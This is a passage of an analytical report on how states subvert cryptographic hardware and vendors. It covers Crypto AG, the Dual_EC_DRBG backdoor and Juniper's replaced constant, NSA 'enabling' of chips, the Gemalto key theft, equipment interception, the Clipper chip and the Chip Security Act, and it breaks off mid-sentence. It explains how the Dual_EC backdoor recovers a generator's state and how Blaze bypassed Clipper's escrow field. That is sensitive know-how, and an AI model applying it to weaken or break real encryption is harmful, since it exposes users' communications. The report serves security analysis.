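### What Swiss intelligence knew

GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service did not stop this, and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the machines itself. It later continued with American consent.

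After Bühler went public, the federal police investigated again. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any manipulation. The foreign intelligence service falsely told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind Crypto AG. In May 1995 the police closed the case without identifying the owners.

The service also kept successive defence ministers uninformed until 2019. The inquiry concluded that Swiss law allowed the service to use the company jointly with a foreign agency, but that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. A vendor's home government may therefore discover the subversion and exploit it, so foreign customers have little reason to rely on that government for protection.

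Crypto AG apparently never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the designs and influence them. But another Swiss supplier, which Swiss television later identified as Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. GPDel concluded that Switzerland needs suppliers that are demonstrably Swiss-owned and develop and manufacture their products in the country. This advice is hard to apply, because the police had been unable to establish who owned Crypto AG, and Omnisec's products were unsafe even though the company was in Switzerland. GPDel's other recommendation, that the state keep enough experts of its own to examine what it buys, has better support.

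### Could it happen at a modern chipmaker?

A state could not easily buy AMD, Intel or NVIDIA in secret, because they are publicly traded and US law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it. A small private supplier that designs one component of a chip would be a more realistic target. A state may also not need to own the vendor. The NSA designed the H-460's encryption while Hagelin still owned Crypto AG, and the purchase mainly protected that arrangement against his death or a sale to someone else.

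The number of engineers is a stronger safeguard. A few researchers at Crypto AG repeatedly found the flaws, and a large chipmaker employs tens of thousands of people, some of whom will later work for competitors. But perhaps only a small team understands a particular piece of closed firmware. Engineers can also have well-founded suspicions for years without warning customers, as happened at Crypto AG, where Caflisch stayed until 1995.

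Outside researchers have made Crypto AG's main technique, selling deliberately weakened algorithms, much harder to use. By the late 1980s the NSA already doubted that it could keep designing weak algorithms that would survive academic scrutiny. Chips now use public standards such as AES, and anyone can check that a chip's output matches the standard. Secret designs can't be checked this way. Crypto Museum reports that in 2023 the Dutch company Midnight Blue published five vulnerabilities in the encryption of TETRA, a radio system that emergency services use in many countries, after reverse-engineering its algorithms.

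It also does not show that a chip chose its keys at random. Hackaday's *Project Rubicon* (2020) compares the H-460 with Intel's random number instruction, which several groups of software developers chose not to trust. They had no proof that Intel had weakened it, but software can combine several sources of randomness so that one bad source does not compromise the key. A customer has no similar way to rely less on the firmware that protects a virtual machine's memory.

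Giving each customer a different version has become easier. Crypto AG had to take machines back or send out new chips, while a chipmaker can supply special firmware electronically without changing the hardware.

The risk of trusting a brand applies almost fully to today's hardware security vendors too. Crypto AG's customers knew they had bought genuine machines from a respected Swiss company. Attestation would not have helped them, because a weak H-460 was a genuine product built to a design its maker had approved.

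## A rigged standard and a paid default: Dual_EC_DRBG

Unlike the weak algorithms that Crypto AG's owners hid from customers in its machines, the NSA's random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, was public. NIST published every step of it in a 2006 standard, and any company could implement it. It very probably still contained a backdoor, because the standard included constants that the NSA had chosen in secret.

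### What a random number generator does

A computer collects a small amount of physical randomness from its hardware, and a program called a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as other programs need. The generator keeps an internal number called its state. For each request, it computes an output from the state and replaces the state with a new one. It follows a fixed procedure, so anyone who learns the state can compute all later outputs.

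Some outputs become secret keys, but others are public. When a browser and a web server start an encrypted connection, for example, each sends the other a fresh random number that eavesdroppers can read. A safe generator must stop them from using these numbers to work out its internal state.

### The state, the two points and the output

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. Adding two points by a fixed rule gives another point on the curve, and adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even if s is very large, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from P and sP.

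The standard supplies two points, P and Q. In its smallest version, the state is a 256-bit number s. Writing x(...) for the x-coordinate of a point, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the new state, s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. Compute r₁ = x(s₁Q).
3. Discard the first 16 bits of r₁ and output the other 240.

The next step starts with s₂ = x(s₁P). The generator thus uses P to update its state and Q to produce its output.

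### The secret link between P and Q

Some number d always exists such that P = dQ. Calculating d from the two points would mean breaking elliptic curve cryptography in general. But whoever chooses the points can pick a secret number first and use it to compute one point from the other.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how someone who knows d can use a single block of output:

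1. Try all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits.
2. For each one, use the curve's equation to find the point R with that x-coordinate. There are usually two such points or none, and when there are two, both lead to the same answer.
3. Multiply R by d. If the guess is right, R is s₁Q, and therefore

dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. The attacker checks the candidates against anything the victim sends later and discards the wrong ones. The attacker can then predict every later output, including secret keys. Earlier outputs stay safe because the attacker cannot run the generator backwards.

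A clock with 101 hours can illustrate the trick. Its numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again, so 112 becomes 11. Let Q = 7 and d = 5, so P = 5 × 7 = 35. If the secret state is 12, the full output is 12 × 7 = 84, but the generator discards the first digit and publishes only 4. The next state is 12 × 35 = 420, which becomes 16. The next full output is 16 × 7 = 112, which becomes 11, so the generator publishes 1.

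The attacker has seen only a 4 and a 1. Ten numbers on the clock end in 4. The attacker multiplies each by 5 to get a possible next state, and multiplies that by 7 to get the output that would follow.

| Possible full output | 4 | 14 | 24 | 34 | 44 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 84 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state (× 5) | 20 | 70 | 19 | 69 | 18 | 68 | 17 | 67 | 16 | 66 |
| Next full output (× 7) | 39 | 86 | 32 | 79 | 25 | 72 | 18 | 65 | 11 | 58 |

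Only 84 leads to an output ending in 1, so the state must now be 16. The attacker can then calculate that the next state will be 55 and the next full output 82. On a clock, anyone could find d by dividing 35 by 7, but nobody has published a comparable shortcut for the real curve.

The attack also works on real software. Bernstein and colleagues did not know the NSA's d, so they and other researchers put their own points into four widely available encryption libraries. They then attacked TLS connections with 16 processors. The attack on one library took less than three seconds. The attack on another took up to 64 minutes because that library revealed only 28 consecutive bytes of output, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16. The attacker can record a connection and decrypt it years later.

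In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal to lengthen the public random numbers in TLS, which would have greatly reduced the computation needed for the slower attacks. Its stated reason was that the existing numbers were too short for high security, but Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that exploits their length.

### How it became a standard

NIST wrote its standard alongside a similar one from X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, and the NSA took part in both. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted at ISO, the international standards organisation, approved a draft that did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included the generator. In 2005, ISO published a standard that contained it.

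In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret needed for the backdoor. A different procedure could have produced Q without leaving anyone with such a secret, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

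In a January 2005 patent application, two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, described the backdoor and ways to avoid it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, which did not ask for it to be kept secret. The X9 group also learned of the problem that year. The NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted to keep them so that existing devices could be certified.

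NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised against doing so. Products also had to use the NSA's points to get the federal certification that many government purchases require.

In early 2006 academics showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, which alone should have disqualified it. Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and made the backdoor impractical. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard in June with the bias intact.

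The first version let programs mix extra data, such as the time, into the state between requests. This often defeated the backdoor by breaking the link between the visible output and the next state. In March 2007 NIST added another state update that restored the link. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs from someone who stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this better without helping an attacker.

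### What the public knew in 2007

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented the attack at a major cryptography conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they noted that the standard did not explain where Q came from. They could not tell whether anyone knew the secret number. In November Schneier (2007) told readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number and left the standard unchanged.

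In September 2013 The New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, as part of a wider programme against commercial encryption. Most cryptographers had assumed that nobody would use a generator that was suspect and thousands of times slower than its rivals, but NIST's records listed dozens of products that included it. It was the default in BSAFE, a toolkit from RSA Security that other companies built into their products.

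Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to use different points. This innocent explanation could explain why the NSA wanted its own points certified, but not why it stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate Q, or why it would pay a company to make the generator a default. The case against the NSA is strong but remains circumstantial, because nobody has published the real d.

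### The RSA contract

*Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013), published by Reuters that December, cited two people familiar with the contract who said RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought the company had been wrong to agree, and several said government officials had misled it by presenting the generator as an advance.

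A fuller version of the article in Lincoln Daily News says that business managers handled the deal and that most of the company's research group had left. It also says that RSA adopted the generator before NIST approved it, and that the NSA cited the generator's early use inside the government to argue for approval.

In a reply reproduced by Princeton CITP, RSA "categorically" denied a secret contract to include a "known flawed" generator. RSA said it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption. It added that users could always pick another generator, and that it relied on NIST to settle the doubts that arose in 2007. The reply did not mention the $10 million. According to eWeek, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, did not mention it either when he addressed the controversy at the company's annual conference in February 2014. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman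 Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that at least nine speakers had withdrawn from the event.

Both accounts could be true, since RSA could have taken the money without knowing about the flaw. Princeton CITP thinks RSA probably didn't know at the time, but asks why the company kept the generator as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. NIST's approval was a reason to offer Dual_EC_DRBG as an option, but NIST never recommended it as the default. NIST was also relying on the NSA, which weakens RSA's appeal to NIST's approval.

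### Withdrawal and self-review

NIST advised against using the generator within days of the news reports in September 2013. It removed the generator from a draft revision of the standard on 21 April 2014 (NIST, 2014), and the final version, published in June 2015, also left it out.

NIST asked outside experts what had gone wrong, and their individual assessments appear in a 2014 report to NIST. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, found it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor, but thought NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. NIST had no elliptic curve specialist at the time and deferred to the NSA on the subject. A NIST employee told the experts that NIST had asked whether there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

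NIST promised to name NSA co-authors in future documents and to hire more cryptographers. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) admitted that new procedures would mostly not be enough to prevent a repeat. He put more hope in independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture.

### Juniper and the replaced Q

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS in October 2008. ScreenOS was the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen devices, which ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that companies use to connect their offices over the internet. Juniper took two precautions that seemed to avoid the problem. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's, and ScreenOS was supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw numbers that the attack needs.

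Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the software. The second generator never ran in the default configuration. It was meant to loop until a counter showed that it had produced 32 bytes, but the routine that called Dual_EC_DRBG used the same counter and had already set it to 32, so the loop was skipped. The routine had also left Dual_EC_DRBG's raw output in the memory where other programs looked for the finished random numbers.

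The same release lengthened the public random number that a device sends at the start of a VPN connection from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, so it would have been impractical at the old length. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from using more than 20 bytes. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. The intruder also updated the expected answer in the software's self-test so that the test still passed. Anyone who knew the d for the new Q could then decrypt intercepted VPN traffic. Juniper distributed the altered software in official releases for more than three years. In October 2013, after the news about Dual_EC_DRBG, it assured customers that it used its own points, although by then its software contained the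 intruder's Q.

Juniper announced in December 2015 that a code review had found "unauthorized code". Juniper's first repair restored its own Q, and it promised to remove the generator only after the press covered the researchers' findings. Checkoway and colleagues then bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted three kinds of VPN connection from recorded traffic.

### Who was responsible

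SecurityWeek reports that Juniper told members of Congress it had added Dual_EC_DRBG at the request of a customer it did not name, and that it believed a foreign government was behind the attack. In September 2021 Bloomberg identified the customer as the US Defense Department, in an article reproduced by BreachExchange. Former employees said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the generator and some engineers had been uneasy about adding it. Bloomberg attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation.

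This is the best public evidence about who was responsible, but it depends on anonymous sources and a document that outsiders cannot examine. Bloomberg also says the hackers returned in 2014 and made another change. If that change was the secret administrator password that Juniper also found in its code, the date is wrong, because Checkoway and colleagues traced the password to a release from April 2013.

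Juniper has never explained how it generated its original Q, and examining the software can't show whether anyone knew the corresponding d. If nobody knew it, the 2008 software had no usable backdoor until the intruder created one by changing Q. If the NSA or someone else knew it, the intruder took over a working backdoor and locked them out.

### Can a backdoor serve only its maker?

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for access that it believes others cannot exploit. Dual_EC_DRBG is the best technical case for the idea. Anyone who discovers an ordinary flaw, such as Infineon's accidentally weak keys, can exploit it, but Shumow and Ferguson worked out exactly how this backdoor operated and still could not use it.

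The idea works only while d stays secret and the Q in the product stays the same. Keeping d secret is difficult because it is a single 256-bit number that would work against every product using the same points. A spy could copy it in seconds, and the government could not cancel it without persuading every vendor to change its products.

The Juniper attack shows how the second condition can fail. The intruder only had to replace one constant to turn the generator into a private backdoor, because everything else was already in place. This did not require stealing a secret or solving a hard mathematical problem. Felten had warned of this kind of abuse in his 2014 assessment, before the attack became public. He argued that Dual_EC_DRBG's backdoor could not be exclusive to the NSA, partly because a vendor or a malicious insider could substitute other points.

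The intruder made silent decryption of traffic possible by replacing Q. Without Dual_EC_DRBG, this would have taken much larger changes to the source code, which reviewers would have been more likely to notice. No test of the output could have revealed the new Q, because the numbers looked as random as before. A defender of exclusive backdoors could reply that someone who can edit a company's source code can plant any flaw they like. The secret administrator password supports this reply, since it had nothing to do with Dual_EC_DRBG and also went unnoticed for more than two years. But an attacker had to log in to each device to use the password, whereas the new Q required no login.

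A government that relies on such a backdoor also has a reason to keep quiet when a rival takes it over. If the NSA knew Juniper's original d, it might have noticed in 2012 that d no longer worked on updated devices. Warning Juniper would have protected the American agencies that used its equipment, but might have revealed the NSA's access. There is no public evidence that the NSA faced this choice.

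A constant etched into a chip's silicon would be harder to replace than one in Juniper's software. To replace one in firmware, a rival would need the vendor's signature. But if an intruder changed the source code and the vendor signed the result without noticing, attestation would still succeed.

### Good faith and certification

A vendor could have included the NSA's backdoor in its product by following a government standard, without being ordered or paid to and without suspecting that the backdoor was there. More than 50 certified cryptographic modules included Dual_EC_DRBG, though many used another generator by default. A state that controls part of a standard can therefore weaken many companies' products without asking any of them to cooperate. The argument's third premise, which concerns whether a vendor would refuse an order, doesn't matter if the state never has to give one.

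Certification made this worse by requiring the suspect points. A vendor that distrusted the NSA could generate its own points, but that version of Dual_EC_DRBG could not be certified. Juniper's certificate covered its second generator instead, and the testing laboratory did not notice that this generator never ran. In *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, Green (2021) says that the public certification documents did not mention that the devices used Dual_EC_DRBG. Laboratories also certified a version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, in which Dual_EC_DRBG failed its self-test every time and so could not run.

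Because the design was public, outsiders identified the backdoor about a year after NIST published the standard. But customers benefited only if their vendors acted on the warning, and in 2013 Dual_EC_DRBG was still the default generator in BSAFE, which companies built into their products.

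## Covert partners and unwitting vendors in the chip industry

Companies that built Dual_EC_DRBG into their products may not have known that it weakened them. When a state subverts a chip, the vendor's leaders may have agreed to it, an employee may have done it without their knowledge, or outsiders may have altered the product or stolen the vendor's secrets. The customer may be equally exposed in each case. A vendor's willingness to refuse matters only if the state asks its leaders, and a leader's honest denial is less reassuring if someone else could have subverted the chip.

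Much of the public evidence on chips comes from documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA. They show that the agency wanted to make commercial encryption chips exploitable, but they don't show whether any particular chipmaker's leaders agreed to help.

### The SIGINT Enabling Project

In *SIGINT Enabling*, a secret budget request for 2013, the NSA sought $254.9 million for a project to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the designs of commercial products. (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is spying on communications and other electronic signals.) The agency had spent $298.6 million on the project in 2011. The design changes would let the NSA exploit the products without "the consumer and other adversaries" noticing any loss of security.

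The NSA planned to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and to influence standards for public-key technology. It also aimed to "exploit foreign trusted computing platforms and technologies", which is the aim closest to trusted hardware. At the time, "trusted computing" usually meant security chips that measure a computer's software as it starts, and Intel and AMD had not yet released their protected environments for cloud servers. The NSA did not name the platforms or say whether it needed their vendors' help.

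About $215 million of the request, or 84%, was for contract services. Some of this may have gone to vendors, but the NSA also pays defence contractors for technical work, and the budget does not separate the two.

*Revealed* (Ball, Borger and colleagues, September 2013), a joint investigation by the Guardian, The New York Times and ProPublica, reported that the US government learned a foreign intelligence target had ordered new computer equipment, and that the American manufacturer agreed to put a backdoor in it before shipping. This is unusually direct evidence of a vendor sabotaging one customer's order, but it comes from a single anonymous source. The journalists did not name the manufacturer or say whether the company had received a legal order.

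### What "enabling" a chip means

One of the project's goals for 2013 was to finish "enabling" certain encryption chips used in VPN and web encryption devices. The New York Times blacked out part of this description when it published the budget request. In January 2016, soon after Juniper found unauthorised code in its software, The Intercept restored the missing words, "the two leading encryption chips", but said they did not definitively show which chips the NSA meant. The agency declined to comment.

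If the NSA succeeded, the effects could have been widespread, because many companies may use the same popular chip in their products. But "enabling" could mean several quite different things.

| Possible meaning | What the vendor would know |
|---|---|
| The vendor weakened the chip at the NSA's request | Its leaders, or the managers who agreed, would know |
| The vendor followed a standard or advice that the NSA had rigged | Possibly nothing |
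| An employee working for the NSA weakened the chip | Only that employee would know |
| The NSA found an ordinary flaw and worked out how to use it | Nothing, unless someone else reported the flaw |

The project's general description suggests a deliberate weakness, since it refers to design changes that the NSA knows about beforehand. Ball and colleagues left both possibilities open, reporting that by 2013 the project had found ways into some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by secretly exploiting existing flaws. The NSA also used the word "enabling" loosely. Elsewhere in the same request, it wrote of enabling the encryption in a satellite signal, which need not involve changing a product's design.

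The word "enabled" is therefore good evidence that the NSA believed it could exploit a chip. It does not show that anyone weakened the chip on purpose, and even a deliberate weakness would not show that the vendor knew. The project's description allows for both covert influence and open cooperation.

### Cavium

Jacob Appelbaum, who reported on the Snowden documents as a journalist, wrote in a footnote to his 2022 doctoral thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology that Cavium, an American processor designer, "is listed as a successful SIGINT 'enabled' CPU vendor". He added that his own internet router contained a Cavium processor. *Some new snippets from the Snowden documents* (2023), an article on a signals intelligence blog, quotes the footnote.

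Appelbaum said in Computer Weekly's *New revelations from the Snowden archive surface* that successful enabling is "by definition the introduction of intentional security vulnerabilities", and gave a sabotaged random number generator as an example. He thought that the product's owners and developers were unaware in most such cases, and he did not say that Cavium had cooperated or known.

His definition is too confident, because Ball and colleagues described exploiting existing flaws as an alternative to inserting backdoors. Nobody has published the document that lists Cavium, so outsiders cannot check its date, its context or which products it covered. The blog article also describes mistakes elsewhere in the thesis. For example, Appelbaum attributed the name "Equation Group" to the NSA, though the Russian security company Kaspersky coined it. These errors do not contradict the footnote on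 Cavium, but they are a reason to want to see the original document.

No published document identifies Cavium as the maker of one of the "two leading encryption chips", though its products included processors for encrypting network traffic.

Marvell, which bought Cavium in 2018, told Computer Weekly that it "does not implement 'backdoors' for any government" and that it bases all its implementations on published security standards. It did not answer questions about whether it had investigated the claim or whether customers were still using the chips. Appelbaum says he also wrote to the company in detail and never heard back.

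Marvell's denial covers its current practices, but the question is what Cavium or one of its employees may have done before 2013. Following published standards is only a partial defence, because Dual_EC_DRBG was a published standard. Still, Marvell would have trouble proving its innocence when nobody has told it which chip or weakness to examine. If Appelbaum described the document accurately, the NSA thought it could exploit at least one Cavium product, but how it did so and whether Cavium helped remain unknown.

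Appelbaum also described a different product that its makers, or someone working on it, had deliberately weakened. According to his thesis, the NSA's archive contains an example of software already in use whose secret-key generation had been "sabotaged by design", along with a rule for collecting everything encrypted with it. He did not name the software but published a hash, apparently so that he could later prove what he had known. This would be clearer evidence of sabotage than the word "enabled", but it concerns software, and outsiders cannot check it either.

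### Employees and other people close to a vendor

A state that recruits an employee does not have to persuade the company's leaders, who can then honestly deny any involvement. The employee needs access to something useful and must avoid colleagues' attention. Avoiding attention is easier when copying information than when changing a design that other engineers will review.

In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had accepted money and an expensive watch while giving Saudi officials information about users. They accused a second employee, who had left the country, of looking up thousands of accounts. Neither man had to alter Twitter's product. Someone with similar access at a chipmaker could pass on reports of unfixed flaws or, in the worst case, secrets from individual chips.

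An engineer who planted a flaw would be harder to identify, because colleagues who found it might take it for an ordinary mistake and fix it. The lack of a well-known case in the chip industry is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

Foreign intelligence services may also target a company's leaders. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a person close to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was passing information to Beijing, according to *Nvidia opens probe into Huang amid reports China spied on him* (2026). China denies it. NVIDIA's board announced an investigation on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets. US agencies have since given different accounts. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional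 hearing* (2026) that the FBI considered the person neither an officer nor an asset of Chinese intelligence. On 5 December the CIA's director broadly confirmed that the person had ties to Chinese intelligence, according to Political Wire (2026), which quoted The New York Times. None of these reports alleges that anyone tampered with NVIDIA's products.

### Keys stolen from vendors

Stolen keys are as useful to a state as keys that a court orders a vendor to hand over, but the vendor has no chance to object to the theft. Ball and colleagues describe an NSA database of encryption keys for particular commercial products. If the database lacked a key, analysts could ask another NSA service to try to obtain it. Independent cryptographers told the journalists that the agency probably got many of the keys by hacking into companies' servers.

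The NSA also took care to hide how it had obtained the keys. It gave decrypted messages to agencies outside signals intelligence only if someone could have acquired the keys legally, so a criminal trial that used the messages would be unlikely to reveal a theft.

The best-known reported theft involved Gemalto, a Dutch company that made about two billion SIM cards a year. Each SIM card contains a chip with a secret key, and the mobile network has a copy. The phone and the network use this key to create the temporary keys that encrypt calls. On older networks, someone with the SIM's key and a recording of the radio signal can decrypt the call without the network's help.

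In February 2015 The Intercept reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into Gemalto's systems. They had searched employees' private communications to learn how the company sent files of keys to mobile networks, then collected the files in transit. GCHQ staff wrote in 2010 that they believed they had access to Gemalto's entire network.

Gemalto replied six days later. It agreed that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but said the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said that by 2010 it was using a secure system to send keys to most customers, and that any stolen keys would have exposed only calls on 2G networks. It also said it had never supplied SIM cards to four of the twelve mobile networks named in the documents.

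The point about the four networks suggests that the agencies got some of their keys from other suppliers. Gemalto's account of its own systems was less convincing, because six days is very little time to investigate attacks made several years earlier by two of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. A smaller theft was also still possible, since Gemalto conceded that it had not used the secure system for every delivery.

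Gemalto had to send each network a copy of its subscribers' secret keys. A chipmaker doesn't have to do this for attestation, because customers need only the chip's public key. But a chipmaker that keeps copies of its chips' secrets, as Intel does with some and AMD apparently does, must protect a similar collection. Storing these secrets in hardware security modules makes them much harder to steal than files sent to customers, but the modules offer less protection if an intruder can take over the systems allowed to use them.

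### Equipment intercepted in transit

A state can also tamper with a product after it leaves the vendor. An internal NSA article from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published with his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*, describes how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to its targets. Staff took the packages to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. One implant contacted the NSA several months later and gave the agency a way to explore the target's network.

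A photograph with the article showed people opening a Cisco box. Cisco said it had not cooperated, and its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama in May 2014. The company later offered to ship particularly sensitive customers' equipment to addresses with no obvious link to them, so that an agency watching the deliveries would find it harder to choose the right box.

This is stronger evidence than the budget request's line on chips because the NSA described the method step by step and reported a success. It also shows that an agency may be able to add a backdoor to one customer's hardware without the vendor's help.

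Firmware signing would block some versions of this attack, but an intruder who opens the box could still attach a recording device to the memory, like the one Chuang and colleagues built.

Interception works best against a customer who buys a server. A cloud customer usually rents whichever suitable machine is free, so the state would have to alter many servers or persuade the cloud provider to put the customer on a particular one.

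### The disputed Supermicro story

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a unit of the Chinese army had got subcontractors to add chips about the size of a grain of rice to motherboards being made for Supermicro, an American server maker. The chips supposedly let attackers change how a server ran by interfering with the controller that administrators use to manage it remotely. Bloomberg said that the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 unnamed people had confirmed parts of the story.

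Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's article in unusual detail. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, asked Bloomberg to retract the article. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cybersecurity agency both said they had no reason to doubt the denials. In December 2018 Supermicro said that an outside firm had tested its motherboards, including models mentioned in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in February 2021, which Supermicro also denied.

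Such an attack is technically possible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins showed that he could add a tiny chip to a Cisco firewall and use it to gain administrator access, with equipment that cost about $200. But Bloomberg has not given independent experts an altered motherboard to examine, and independent researchers have not found one, though thousands of servers should have offered many chances. A secret investigation might explain some of the official denials, but not this lack of physical evidence. The story is therefore too weak to count as an example of a state subverting hardware.

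Even if the story were true, the implant could have done less to a protected virtual machine, because an implant on the motherboard could reach only encrypted memory.

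## Public mandates and informal pressure on chipmakers

When a public mandate requires a control feature, customers know the feature exists, so the dispute is over who may use it and whether it could later be used for something else. Governments can also influence chipmakers informally through licences, contracts and shareholdings, and outsiders find this pressure much harder to see.

### The Clipper chip

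In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decrypt them. The NSA designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret. Each chip had its own 80-bit device key, which the government split into two parts. NIST held one part and an office of the Treasury held the other, and neither part alone revealed anything about the key. Keeping keys with a third party is called key escrow.

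A call worked as follows:

1. The two phones agreed on a temporary 80-bit key for the call.
2. The sender's chip encrypted the temporary key with its device key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, then encrypted all 128 bits with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field, which the chip sent along with the call.
3. Investigators with legal authority used the family key to read the serial number and asked for both parts of that chip's device key. They could then recover the temporary key and listen.

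The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the access field had a valid checksum. But it did not have the sender's device key, so it could not check whether the field contained the temporary key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a user could exploit this by trying random fields until one passed the checksum. One in 65,536 would pass, and finding one took about 42 minutes on average with the prototype card he tested, which was too slow for starting a phone call but practical for email. The recipient could then decrypt the message normally, but investigators would recover a useless number instead of the key.

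Blaze's finding embarrassed the government but did not endanger users, since it gave eavesdroppers no access to calls. The store of device keys was a greater risk to users, because anyone who stole or misused both halves of the keys could expose every Clipper call.

Clipper was officially voluntary, but the government hoped to make it the usual choice by buying Clipper phones and making them easier to export than other strong encryption. Few private customers wanted them. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a phone whose keys the US government held, and free encryption software did not have this drawback. By 1996 the project had effectively failed.

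### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Its original text, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location checks on exported chips within 180 days. A later version is more flexible. Under the text dated 28 June 2026 from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose among several:

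- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls all the chips (the bill calls these "attestations", but a company makes them, not a chip)
- location checks in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server
- any other method that the department considers reliable enough

The text covers data centre GPUs and similar products but not central processors, so it would not apply to the AMD and Intel processors that protect virtual machines. It also exempts chips in the United States. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which examined an earlier committee version, the Congressional Budget Office expects the work to need about ten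 more government employees and cost $12 million through 2031.

Under one clause, nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, a location-based lock, physical changes to hardware or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's security. The clause protects chipmakers less than it seems to, because it does not forbid the department from requiring such features under other laws. The department must also study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" and may require stronger mechanisms later.

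Some critics consider the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need only be periodic, so a smuggler who knows the date could move the evidence beforehand.

The bill is close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this his first public support for the measures. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill but had not released the final text, which may differ from the June version.

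### How a location check works

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a location check in which "landmark" servers in data centres around the world would send signals to chips and time the replies. Satellite positioning would work less well, because smugglers can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The reply time therefore sets a limit on the chip's distance from the server:

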